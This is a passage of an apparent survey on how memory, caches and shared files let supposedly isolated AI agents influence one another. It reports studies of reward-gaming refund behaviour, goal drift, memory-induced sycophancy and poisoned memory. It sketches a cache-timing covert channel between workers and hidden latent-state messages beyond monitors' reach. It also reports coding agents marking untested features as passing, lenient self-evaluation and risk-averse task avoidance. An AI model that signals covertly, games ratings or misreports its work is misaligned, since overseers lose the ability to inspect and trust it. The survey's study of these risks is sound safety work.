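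In a customer service simulation, an agent's history accumulated on its own over 100 rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Every record in such a case could be accurate, since the customer was pleased. The exact timing is uncertain because the researchers checked only ten test requests every ten rounds.

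*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a different pattern in a simulated household, where safety fell sharply in the early steps and never recovered. It declined further in longer runs of over 800 steps. All the stored experience came from harmless tasks, so screening entries for harmful content would probably have found little to remove.

### Inherited goals

A saved transcript can also pass on a goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while other messages pressed them to reduce emissions. They measured drift as

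0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget.

A fund with 80% of its budget in profitable stocks and 20% in the others has a drift of 0.2.

When starting fresh, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed about zero drift over 30 steps. The stronger models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted during a 30-step run, and continued for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the right goal.

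In another version, the instructions made emissions the goal for 32 steps before a return to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled that phase and the next ten steps, and then the newer models took over, inheriting its portfolio as well as the earlier text. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Many of the others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones.

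Models can also be misled by their own transcripts. When the researchers changed the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued as before.

These results support caution about handing over full histories, but they are narrow. The first handover experiment used one GPT-4o-mini run. In a second setting, an emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the environment. The models also had the whole transcript in context, whereas a memory system might retrieve only a few excerpts.

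### True notes in the wrong place

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a question and a set of notes about a user, some of which were irrelevant to the question. An irrelevant note distorted the median model's answer in 53% of 200 cases. The rate ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B. When the researchers swapped the notes at random between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the failures depended on which notes accompanied the question.

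Failure rates in everyday use are probably much lower, because the researchers searched for cases that triggered the problem and counted a case as a failure if any of three attempts went wrong. A 53% rate on that measure could mean that as few as 22% of individual attempts failed, since 1 − (1 − 0.22)³ is about 0.53.

A saved note can also go out of date. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on conversations in which a user's preference changed. With the full conversation in context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases. The rate was 22–25% with five of the memory systems, 41% with Mem0 and 49% with LightMem.

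A model can still answer incorrectly after the memory system retrieves the updated preference. Qwen3-8B with Mem0 answered correctly in 53% of cases when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference, but in 26% when it retrieved both the old and new ones. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that when memory systems failed, the evidence they needed was retrievable ten times as often as it was missing.

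### False notes believed

Users often say things that are wrong, and a memory system may save these errors. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a related question and counted how often a model switched to the user's wrong option when it had answered correctly without any context. Such a switch is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

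The comparison condition was the plain chat history, which contained the same misconception. GPT-5.2's results were:

| What the model received | Switched on science and medicine | Switched on moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the chat history to 40.2% with Mem0.

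Much of the damage happened when the systems extracted notes, because they tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. On moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or 47 tokens. Its rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's view and 42.1% when it had argued against it, but fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction. The models also relied on notes that were right. When the user had been correct, the memory systems led models to correct 38–43% of their wrong answers on science and medicine, and about 87% on moral questions with Mem0 or MemOS.

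Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, studied agents that choose what to save. Across 1,600 tasks and 16 models, later answers relied on a user's claim 68.1% of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6% if it hadn't. Some of that gap may exist because agents are more likely to save claims they already find convincing.

Someone may also add a false entry deliberately. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how false information in memory affected multiple-choice answers about cybersecurity, machine learning and networking. The false information changed 82 of 1,064 answers, or just under 8%. The weakest model, Phi3-14b, changed 34% of its cybersecurity answers, while GPT-5.4-Mini changed fewer than 1% in any subject. Together with GPT-5.2's low rates on science, this suggests that false notes often don't sway strong models on questions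 they can already answer correctly. A false note about a client's wishes is more dangerous because a model has no independent way to check it.

An entry without an expiry date lasts until someone removes it. If the system retrieves a false entry in one task out of ten, and the entry changes the answer in 8% of those, it would directly affect about 8 of the next 1,000 tasks, or 34 at Phi3-14b's rate of 34%. These estimates leave out indirect effects. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) explains that an agent that imitates a wrong record may save its own mistake as another record for later tasks to imitate. In tests with a driving agent, errors in the initial memory made performance drop rapidly within 500 runs, even when the agent could not add new records. None of these experiments followed one false entry until it stopped having any effect.

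### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a warning, such as Shao and colleagues' instruction to agents to treat memories as references, not rules. With it, refusals of harmful code requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and unsafe behaviour in the other test fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Xiang and colleagues found that a similar warning helped when a note conflicted with evidence but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for personal advice. Asking "Are you sure?" generally made the answers worse.

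Several experiments measured both the benefit of a remedy and its effect on legitimate uses of memory:

| Remedy | Effect on the problem | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that notes may be opinions or misconceptions (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches to the user's wrong moral view fell from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on questions about past conversations fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
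| Extracting notes from the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 20.3% | Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides instead of extracted notes (Bensal and colleagues) | Fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | Accuracy rose from 73.6% to 75.7% |
| Retrieving only notes very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Distortion by irrelevant notes fell from 50% to 0% | Failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% |
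| A separate model chooses the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Distortion fell from 50% to 31% | Failures rose from 19% to 27% |

The summaries look best, but Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow, because their version could not reconcile new information with old summaries. Their method of including the assistant's replies relabelled them as the user's, so the notes often attributed both the mistake and its correction to the user.

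Letting lessons expire can even improve results. Wang and colleagues kept records of past tasks but had the agent write lessons only for the current task and then discard them. Compared with saving the lessons for later, discarding them raised Llama-4-Scout's success rate on household tasks from 26.7% to 54.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%. Both models also did better on shopping tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the old lessons were wrong or merely distracting, and the retained records can still pass on mistakes.

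The researchers also tried gradual expiry, but only for feedback about which kind of lesson to write. With Qwen3-Coder-Next on household tasks, the success rate was 96.0% when the feedback lost half its weight after about 350 steps, 90.0% when it faded about ten times faster, and 88.7% when it never faded. A rate between the two fading rates did worst, at 87.3%, so the results don't point to a general rule about how long to keep entries.

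Provenance labels record where an entry came from. In the system in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), each entry gets a trust level based on how it arrived, with the user's messages ranking above web pages and the output of other agents. The trust level reflects an entry's source rather than its accuracy, so ranking entries by trust can push down an accurate web page. Trust levels also wouldn't have caught the misconceptions in Bensal and colleagues' conversations, which came from the user. The records in *MemLineage* (2026) also list the earlier entries each new one was derived from. That could help someone who deletes a faulty lesson find the entries derived from it, provided the system recorded the links correctly.

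Giving each user a separate memory stops one client's information from reaching another, but it also means that a useful lesson from one client's work can't help the next. It doesn't protect users from their own mistakes either. Bensal and colleagues gave every simulated conversation its own isolated memory, and the sycophancy still appeared. Separating memories by task would do more to keep out irrelevant notes, but an agent would then lose facts that matter in several tasks, such as an allergy that matters for both a restaurant booking and a medical question.

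## Reused caches

A memory system saves text because it might improve later answers. A cache saves results only to avoid repeating work, so in principle it shouldn't change any answer. In practice, people use the word for four quite different things: a model's internal states for text it has already processed, stored answers to identical questions, stored answers that a system also gives to similar questions, and internal states that one model hands to another. (A package cache, which holds downloaded software, is closer to a shared folder.)

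### Identical opening text

A transformer draws on every earlier token to choose the next one. In each layer, it compares the current token with each earlier token's key, which is a list of numbers. It then mixes in a second list from each earlier token, called a value, taking most from the tokens whose keys match best. The key-value cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

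In nearly all chat models, later tokens don't affect how earlier ones are processed, so the keys and values for the start of a prompt are the same whatever follows. Suppose the eight workers that check clauses all receive the same instructions and the full contract, followed by different questions. The system can process the instructions and contract once, save the keys and values, and reuse them for the other seven workers.

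The match must start at the first word. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cache holds "The quick brown fox jumps". A prompt that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the states for the first four words, but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse any.

With exact arithmetic, this kind of reuse doesn't change the probabilities of the possible answers, so it passes the isolation test. Real systems come close to leaving them unchanged. When Gu and colleagues sent identical text to an OpenAI model that turns text into embeddings, the numbers returned after an apparent cache hit differed by about 0.0001 or less. They suspect that the cache stored its numbers at lower precision. A difference this small could occasionally change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses. According to *Same Request, Different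 Answer* (2026), quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision, amplifies the differences that caching causes.

### What response times reveal

The cache also makes replies start sooner, which can reveal that someone recently sent the same text. In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues used this to test which of 17 API providers shared a cache between customers.

In the strictest version of the test, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. An account in a different organisation then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. It asked for only one token in reply, so the response time mostly reflected how long the model took to process the prompt. For comparison, the researchers timed entirely new random prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution, allowing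 a false-alarm rate of one in 100 million.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, one customer's text could speed up another customer's request. OpenAI was among the seven because of its embedding model. Its chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said. The test could miss caches. DeepSeek's service reported cache hits in its replies, but the test found no difference in response times.

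The leak let someone who guessed a text check whether another customer had sent it, but the researchers found no practical way to reconstruct an unknown text token by token. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and each attempt added the guess to the cache, which spoiled later measurements. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their findings, so the results describe services in 2024 and may not apply to current ones.

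Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. This protects customers from one another but doesn't separate workers in a question tree, since all fifteen would normally run under one account. Most workers can't measure response times, but one that can run code and call the model might be able to. The price worker could signal by either sending or not sending an agreed sentence, and the renewal worker could tell which by sending the same sentence and timing the response. A provider could close this channel by delaying cache hits until they take as long as misses, and would still save computation.

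### Stored answers

Ought suggested saving answers instead of internal states, a technique called memoization. Before asking a worker anything, the system checks for a saved response to exactly the same input and reuses it if there is one. This kind of cache would remove nearly all the calls in Hubinger's plain tree.

Pointers let the system reuse saved actions in more cases. If a worker acted without opening a pointer, the action can't have depended on the data behind it, so the system can reuse the action for any other data. Ought's example is the question "What is the length of list #1?" The worker asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, the worker replies 0. If not, the worker asks for the rest of the list, asks for the length of that, and adds 1. Once the system has saved the actions for both cases, it can reuse them to count any list, whatever its length or contents.

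Suppose, however, that the person who handled the empty list carelessly replied 1. Counting any list eventually leads to an empty one, so every count is now one too high. For a list of two missed payments, May and June, the system gets

length of [May, June] = 1 + length of [June] = 1 + 1 + length of [ ] = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

If the contract lets the supplier cancel after three missed payments, the payments worker will wrongly report that the supplier can already cancel. The termination worker gets a renewal count of two instead of one, and the liability worker's count of excluded losses is also too high. The parent can request a recount, but the recount uses the same saved reply and gives the same result.

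Correcting that reply isn't enough, because the system may also have saved answers that depend on it, such as "Yes, the supplier can cancel now." The system needs a record of which answers depend on which, much like the one Ought's persistent workspaces would need to mark work as stale.

If workers always respond to the same screen in the same way, each would have made the mistake anyway, and the cache only saves time. But the responses of people and models often vary. The saved reply then replaces answers that might have been right, and the cache fails the isolation test because whoever answered first influences workers throughout the tree without going through their parents.

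Dai and Jia (2025) point out in *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* that reuse also defeats methods that need several independent attempts. For example, if a program retries a failed task, it may get the same failed answer back. In MAKER, reuse would make the first answer always win the vote 3–0. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the error rate would rise from about one in a million to one in a hundred. Dai and Jia's design, Mnimi, lets programmers specify where a program needs independent samples.

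### Answers to similar questions

An exact cache misses many chances to reuse an answer because people rarely ask the same question in the same words. For this reason, Ought also mentioned software that learns when two questions mean the same thing. A semantic cache approximates this by comparing the embeddings of questions. If a new question is similar enough to an old one, the system returns the old answer.

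Suppose the price worker asks, "Can the supplier raise the price?" and gets the answer "Yes, once a year." A worker in the other half of the tree then asks, "Can the supplier raise the price just after a renewal?" The cache treats the questions as equivalent and returns "Yes, once a year", although the contract freezes the price for twelve months after a renewal. If the second worker had asked first, the price worker might have received "No". The answers depend on which worker asked first and how it worded the question, so this cache fails the isolation test even if the workers are perfectly consistent.

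A stricter similarity threshold prevents only some wrong matches. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that adding a condition to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding. If a question with a different answer is closer to the stored question than a harmless paraphrase is, any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the wrong match. A second model could check every match, but *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) notes that the extra call removes much of the benefit of caching.

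Questions that differ only in a name or number are especially difficult. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 artificial prompts, including a set that differed only in details such as item names and prices. On that set, every answer reused by GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, was wrong. An exact cache reused nothing, which was correct because no prompt occurred twice. Contract questions can easily follow this pattern, as when workers ask for the notice period in clause 12 and then in clause 14.

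The errors are less extreme with ordinary queries. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tested GPTCache on five streams of queries, including chat prompts and web searches, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2% on the share of queries that could receive a wrong answer. With a similarity threshold of 0.97, GPTCache stayed within the limit in 9 of the 15 combinations of stream and limit, and its worst error rate was about ten times the limit. Raising the threshold to 0.99 only increased the number within the limit to 10, and the worst error rate was still about five times the limit.

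Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations. It reuses an answer only where it estimates that the risk is low. It also picks a random share of the questions it could have answered from the cache and sends them to the model as a check. If it checks 5% of them and finds three wrong answers, it estimates that 3 × 95/5 = 57 wrong answers went out unchecked. When errors accumulate too fast to stay within the limit, it reuses fewer answers. This controls the average error rate, but each reused answer still passes from one worker to another outside the tree.

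These limits also measure agreement with the model, which may itself be wrong. In *Many Steps into One* (2026), a semantic cache with such a limit served agents whose own answers were right only 8–38% of the time. Between 62% and 92% of the answers it reused were wrong, mostly because the cache repeated the model's mistakes.

### Internal states as messages

Researchers have also used key-value caches to let models communicate without text. Normally, one agent writes a message and the next processes it from scratch, without access to the first agent's internal states (*KVMARK*, 2026). Passing on those states preserves more information and saves the time needed to write the message.

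*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) connects pairs of different models. Both models read the same question. A connecting network converts the first model's keys and values into a form the second can use, and adds them to the second model's own. A trained switch for each layer turns this addition on or off. The second model then writes the answer. Training changes only the connecting network.

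In one pairing, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received states from a Qwen2.5 model of similar size. Its average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests rose from 37.0% to 48.0%, compared with 42.6% when the other model sent it text. Across three senders, sending states gave 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points higher accuracy than sending text and was about 2.5 times as fast on average.

Much of that gain didn't depend on a different model's knowledge, since accuracy still reached 46.4% when the sender was a copy of the receiver. Training the receiver by itself gave 41.5%. The comparison with text is somewhat uneven because the connecting network was trained and the text exchange wasn't.

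*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that runs a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver on the same model. Only the solver, which runs last, writes text. A model normally turns its final internal state into a word and takes that word as its next input. LatentMAS instead makes a small adjustment to the state and uses it as the next input, for up to 80 steps. It then puts the agent's whole cache, including the states for its instructions, in front of the next agent's.

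On average, LatentMAS was 2.8% more accurate than the same agents communicating by text, or 4.6% when specialists reported to a summariser. It also produced 71–84% fewer tokens and ran about four times as fast. Accuracy didn't always improve. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B scored 53.3% with either method when the agents worked in sequence.

States sent from a child to its parent travel along the tree, so this arrangement can pass the isolation test, but the parent can no longer rephrase or drop individual sentences. In LatentMAS, the planner's states also reach the solver without the critic or refiner selecting what to pass on. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes how successive agents' instructions and reasoning accumulate in the cache, although its own method compresses what they pass on.

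People can't read this cache as text because it consists of large arrays of numbers, and the agents never chose words for their reasoning. An exact translation could also be very long. Zou and colleagues calculate that one reasoning step in Qwen3-4B could hold up to about 236 tokens of text, though the calculation relies on an assumption about how models represent concepts.

For debugging, Zou and colleagues had each agent also write a text from the same context. The system didn't pass these texts on. They checked 100 of them against the final answers. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained errors in 18 of the 20 where the answer was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe. It is useful for finding ordinary mistakes, but a hard problem could cause errors in both the text and the hidden reasoning even if the text doesn't reflect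 that reasoning. The test also doesn't show whether the text would mention everything in the cache, such as an instruction to ignore the liability clause. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark for detecting changes to a cache on its way between agents, but the watermark wouldn't reveal an unwanted message that the sender had put there.

### Traces of deleted text

Internal states can also preserve the influence of deleted text. Aghajohari and colleagues explain that Delethink must clear the key-value cache whenever it clears the model's context. The model wrote the carryover while it could still see its earlier reasoning, so the carryover's keys and values partly depend on that reasoning. If the program deleted the earlier text but kept these states, the text could still affect the next worker's output even though it was no longer in the prompt. Delethink therefore processes the carryover again as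 part of a new prompt, which takes a little extra computation.

Fu and colleagues measured such an effect. A model answered 58.4% of test questions correctly when it saw only the question, and 63.4% when worked examples came first. The researchers then had it process the examples and the question together, deleted the states for the examples and kept those for the question. Accuracy was 62.3%, so almost four-fifths of the gain remained. The experiment doesn't show whether the kept states hold specific facts from the examples or only general guidance on how to answer.

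In the contract case, suppose a worker reads "The supplier is reliable" just before its question. Deleting that sentence from the transcript doesn't remove its influence on the question's saved states. Exact prefix reuse avoids this problem because it reuses states only when all the earlier text is the same. But Gu and colleagues mention that some systems reuse states even when the earlier text differs, which doesn't preserve the model's exact behaviour. A clause's saved states might then come from a worker that had read a misleading note first, so anyone checking for isolation needs to know which method the system uses.

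| Type of cache | What can pass between workers | Can people inspect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prefix reuse | Whether someone recently sent the same text, through response times | The text is readable, but detecting a timing signal requires measurements |
| Stored answers to identical questions | One worker's answer or action | Yes, if the system logs each reuse |
| Stored answers to similar questions | One worker's answer to a differently worded question | Yes, if the log includes both questions |
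| Direct transfer of internal states | Traces of everything the sender read and worked out | Not as text; a parallel written version gives only indirect evidence |

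## Deployed agents that continue one project across sessions

Programming agents now work on single projects for days, and the work requires far more text than fits in one context window. Their developers split it into sessions and leave files for the next session to read. These files serve the same purpose as the notes in Relay and the carryover in Delethink, but they also include the product itself, so a new session may start with thousands of lines of code as well as a page of notes.

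A program called a harness runs this cycle. It calls the model, carries out the model's requests to edit files or run commands, and selects what goes into each context.

### One feature per session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, run in a loop with a broad request such as building a copy of the claude.ai website, didn't produce a finished product. The harness used compaction, in which a model summarises a nearly full context and continues from the summary, but the agent still tried to build everything at once and often ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session had to guess what had happened and spend time getting the app to work again. Later in a project, a new session would sometimes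 see that a lot was finished and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare the project for later ones, partly by creating a Git repository. Git is a tool that saves successive versions of a project, called commits, each with a short message.

| What the first session creates | What later sessions do with it |
|---|---|
| A setup script | Start the app without having to work out how |
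| A feature list, with over 200 entries for the website copy, all marked as failing | Choose a feature to build, and mark it as passing after testing it |
| A progress file | Read what earlier sessions did, and add a summary of their own work |
| A Git repository | Read the recent commit messages, save new work and undo bad changes |

Each later session then follows roughly the same routine:

1. It checks which directory it is in and reads the progress file and the recent Git history.
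2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that is still failing.
3. It starts the app and tests something basic, such as sending a chat message. If an earlier session left the app broken, it repairs that first.
4. It builds the one feature and tests it in a browser, as a user would.
5. It commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the feature list and the progress file.

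Anthropic calls the first session the "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", but they all have the same tools and system instructions and differ only in their initial user prompt.

The feature list is in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's experiments suggested that models were less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite it than a list in Markdown, a text format. Coding agents are allowed to change only the field that records whether a feature passes. The prompt contains a strongly worded instruction not to delete or edit the tests, but no technical restriction stops agents from doing so. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, acknowledge in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits.

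Agents also tended to mark features as passing without testing them properly. Giving them a browser improved this a great deal, but they couldn't see certain pop-up windows, and features that used those windows had more bugs. A feature wrongly marked as passing can stay broken, because agents in later sessions choose from the features still marked as failing. They have no particular reason to recheck the others unless their basic test happens to cover the broken one.

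The first session has even more influence, since all the others work from its list. Wilson said it could list hundreds of features, forcing later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. In a question tree, a parent could withdraw a bad sub-question after seeing the answers, but here the first session ends before work on the list begins, so it can't do the same.

Some harnesses pass on much less. In an open-source agent loop published by Apache, each new run receives the open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) and the local branches holding earlier work. Without the branches, the agent would rebuild the same top-priority item on every run. To avoid this, it only needs to know which items someone has already started.

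### Sixteen agents and one compiler

Sessions can also run side by side. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published in February 2026 by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

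Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, on its own copy of the code. There was no lead agent, and the agents didn't message each other. They coordinated through a shared Git repository:

1. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a folder called "current_tasks". If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another.
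2. The agent did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and removed its claim.
3. The harness started a new session in a fresh container.

Carlini also told the agents to keep detailed documentation and progress files. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep a running list of approaches that had failed. The list saves agents in later sessions from repeating those approaches, but it could also discourage them from retrying one that failed only because of a mistake in carrying it out.

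The separate containers matter less for isolation than the repository, which connects every pair of agents as the shared file did in the contract example. Git does keep old versions, so a person can trace which commit introduced a line unless someone has rewritten the history.

The agents' changes often conflicted, though Claude could usually resolve the conflicts. The arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working well when the agents started compiling Linux, which is effectively one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

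Carlini solved this by dividing the task again. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result didn't work, the bug was in one of those files, and a further test could narrow it down. Different agents could then fix different bugs. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them. These pairs are like the price and renewal clauses in the contract example, which are dangerous only in combination.

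Near the end, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini introduced automatic checks on every change, but the problem persisted as the compiler approached the limits of the model's ability. The compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. His review is useful outside evidence about the compiler, but it provides little evidence about how the agents affected one another.

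### Locks and planners at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had more trouble with claims. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes running hundreds of agents at once on a single project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. One of the projects was a web browser.

At first, Cursor's agents all had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. An agent had to lock a task before starting it, but agents held locks too long or forgot to release them. The Decoder reports that 20 agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Some also wrote to the file without taking a lock, according to a summary on d3dev.pages.dev. Cursor tried replacing the locks with a rule that a write fails if the shared state has changed since the agent last read it.

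The agents also became risk-averse, making small, safe changes and avoiding difficult tasks, so they worked for long periods without real progress. Lack of responsibility was as much a problem as file access, because the shared task list didn't make any agent responsible for finishing a hard feature.

Cursor then introduced a hierarchy. According to Willison's summary in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. This is closer to a question tree, except that the workers still build one codebase and can influence each other through it.

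It isn't clear why claiming tasks worked for Carlini's 16 agents but not for Cursor's 20. Carlini's agents may have had more independent tasks, so an agent that found one taken could move on to another instead of waiting.

### A log outside the model

A progress file contains only what an agent wrote down. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service, also keeps a log of everything that happened. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls this log the "session", so a session in that sense can cover several context windows. The log is append-only and sits outside both the model's context and the harness.

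In an earlier version, the log, the harness and the agent's working files shared one container, so the log was lost if the container failed. Now a new harness can fetch the log after a crash and continue from the last event.

The log also makes compaction less risky. Without it, details left out of a summary are lost, and it is hard to know in advance what later steps will need. With the full log, the harness can retrieve any stretch of it, such as the events just before a particular action. The harness can also transform those events before they reach the model, so a complete log doesn't by itself show what the model saw at each step. An investigator would also need a record of the assembled contexts.

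Anthropic also separated the parts for security. Previously, code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as access credentials. An attacker who tricked Claude into reading the credentials could have started new, unrestricted sessions and given them work. Anthropic now keeps the credentials out of reach of that code. But the design also lets one agent hand its working environment to another, presumably including any files left there.

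In May 2026 Anthropic added a feature called "dreaming" to Claude Managed Agents. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and reorganises the memories. It can detect a recurring mistake that no single agent would notice, but it can also spread a wrong lesson from one agent's work to agents that never shared a task with it. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

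### Clearing the context, or not

Compaction shortens an agent's history so that the same agent can continue. A context reset clears the history and starts a fresh agent, which receives only a written handover with the state of the work and the next steps. *Harness design for long-running application development* explains that Anthropic added resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the agent was still working from a version of its earlier history. Resets did, but they made the harness more complicated and each run slower and more expensive.

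With Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had largely disappeared. Anthropic dropped the resets and let the agents work in one continuous session with automatic compaction. In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson place the change one model later, between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. According to both accounts, Anthropic dropped the resets because they had become unnecessary overhead.

Anthropic introduced the clean breaks to improve performance and removed them when they no longer helped. If a safety case relied on short contexts, someone would have to insist on keeping the breaks despite the drawbacks.

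Removing resets can also make the work harder to inspect. A programmer writing on slhck.info (2026) used compaction heavily at first, but on returning to a session couldn't easily see what the summary had kept or discarded, and came to prefer written handovers. Prabaker and Wilson also warn that summaries lose information and can drift, and their simplified harness still keeps its shared state in files.

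### Subagents that return a summary

The same developers also use fresh contexts within a project by having a lead agent delegate tasks to subagents. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens but often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens.

Subagents work in isolation to save the lead agent's attention. Models get worse at recalling information as their context grows, so a lead agent works better without every search result and dead end in its context. But isolation doesn't keep the subagent's steps small, and it may hide most of them. If a subagent works through 50,000 tokens and returns 1,500, the lead agent sees 3% as much text, in words the subagent chose. Ought, by contrast, wanted workers whose whole contribution someone could check.

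Subagents in Anthropic's hosted service work in parallel on a shared file system, so they can affect each other through files, as in Claude Code. The lead agent can also return to a subagent midway through a job, and the subagent remembers what it has done. The subagent is therefore more like the continuing agents in strong HCH than a worker that answers only once. Developers can at least trace which agent did what, and in what order.

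Developers sometimes isolate an agent so that it can judge independently. The hosted service can assign a separate grader to check work against a list of requirements, with its own context window so that the first agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. Anthropic had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would identify a real problem, then talk itself into approving the work. But making the evaluator strict was much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

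The evaluator in those experiments was not fully independent, because the agent building the app could influence the standard for its own work. Before each stage, the builder proposed what it would build and how to test it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. One stage of a game editor had 27 test criteria. People could read the files afterwards to see how the agents had reached agreement.

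### What the developers compared

Most of this evidence comes from reports by Anthropic and Cursor, which sell the products they describe. Both companies report failures in some detail, but they were trying to find out what makes agents productive, so even their comparisons can't show how much isolation matters.

In the most detailed comparison, Anthropic gave the task of building a program for making retro video games to a single agent and to a team of three: a planner, a builder and an evaluator. In the single agent's program, the game didn't respond to the controls. The team produced a playable game, but its run cost over 20 times as much, about $200 according to Prabaker. The team had separate contexts, but it also had a detailed plan, outside criticism and a far larger budget, and any of these could explain the better result.

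Anthropic later removed parts of the harness one at a time, which is more informative. Without the planner, the builder produced an app with fewer features. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the builder could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. None of these tests changed only what the agents could read while keeping the roles and budget the same.

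A useful control for Carlini's compiler would have been a second team of agents with the same tests and budget, but with a parent agent passing each worker only the files and notes its task required. Comparing the two teams might have shown how much the shared repository helped and how much harm it did. Another simple experiment would be to put a misleading line in a progress file and count how many later sessions acted on it. The developers report neither experiment. They mainly measured whether the software worked, and Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done, when that is rarely true.

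## Cases where separate runs turned out to share state

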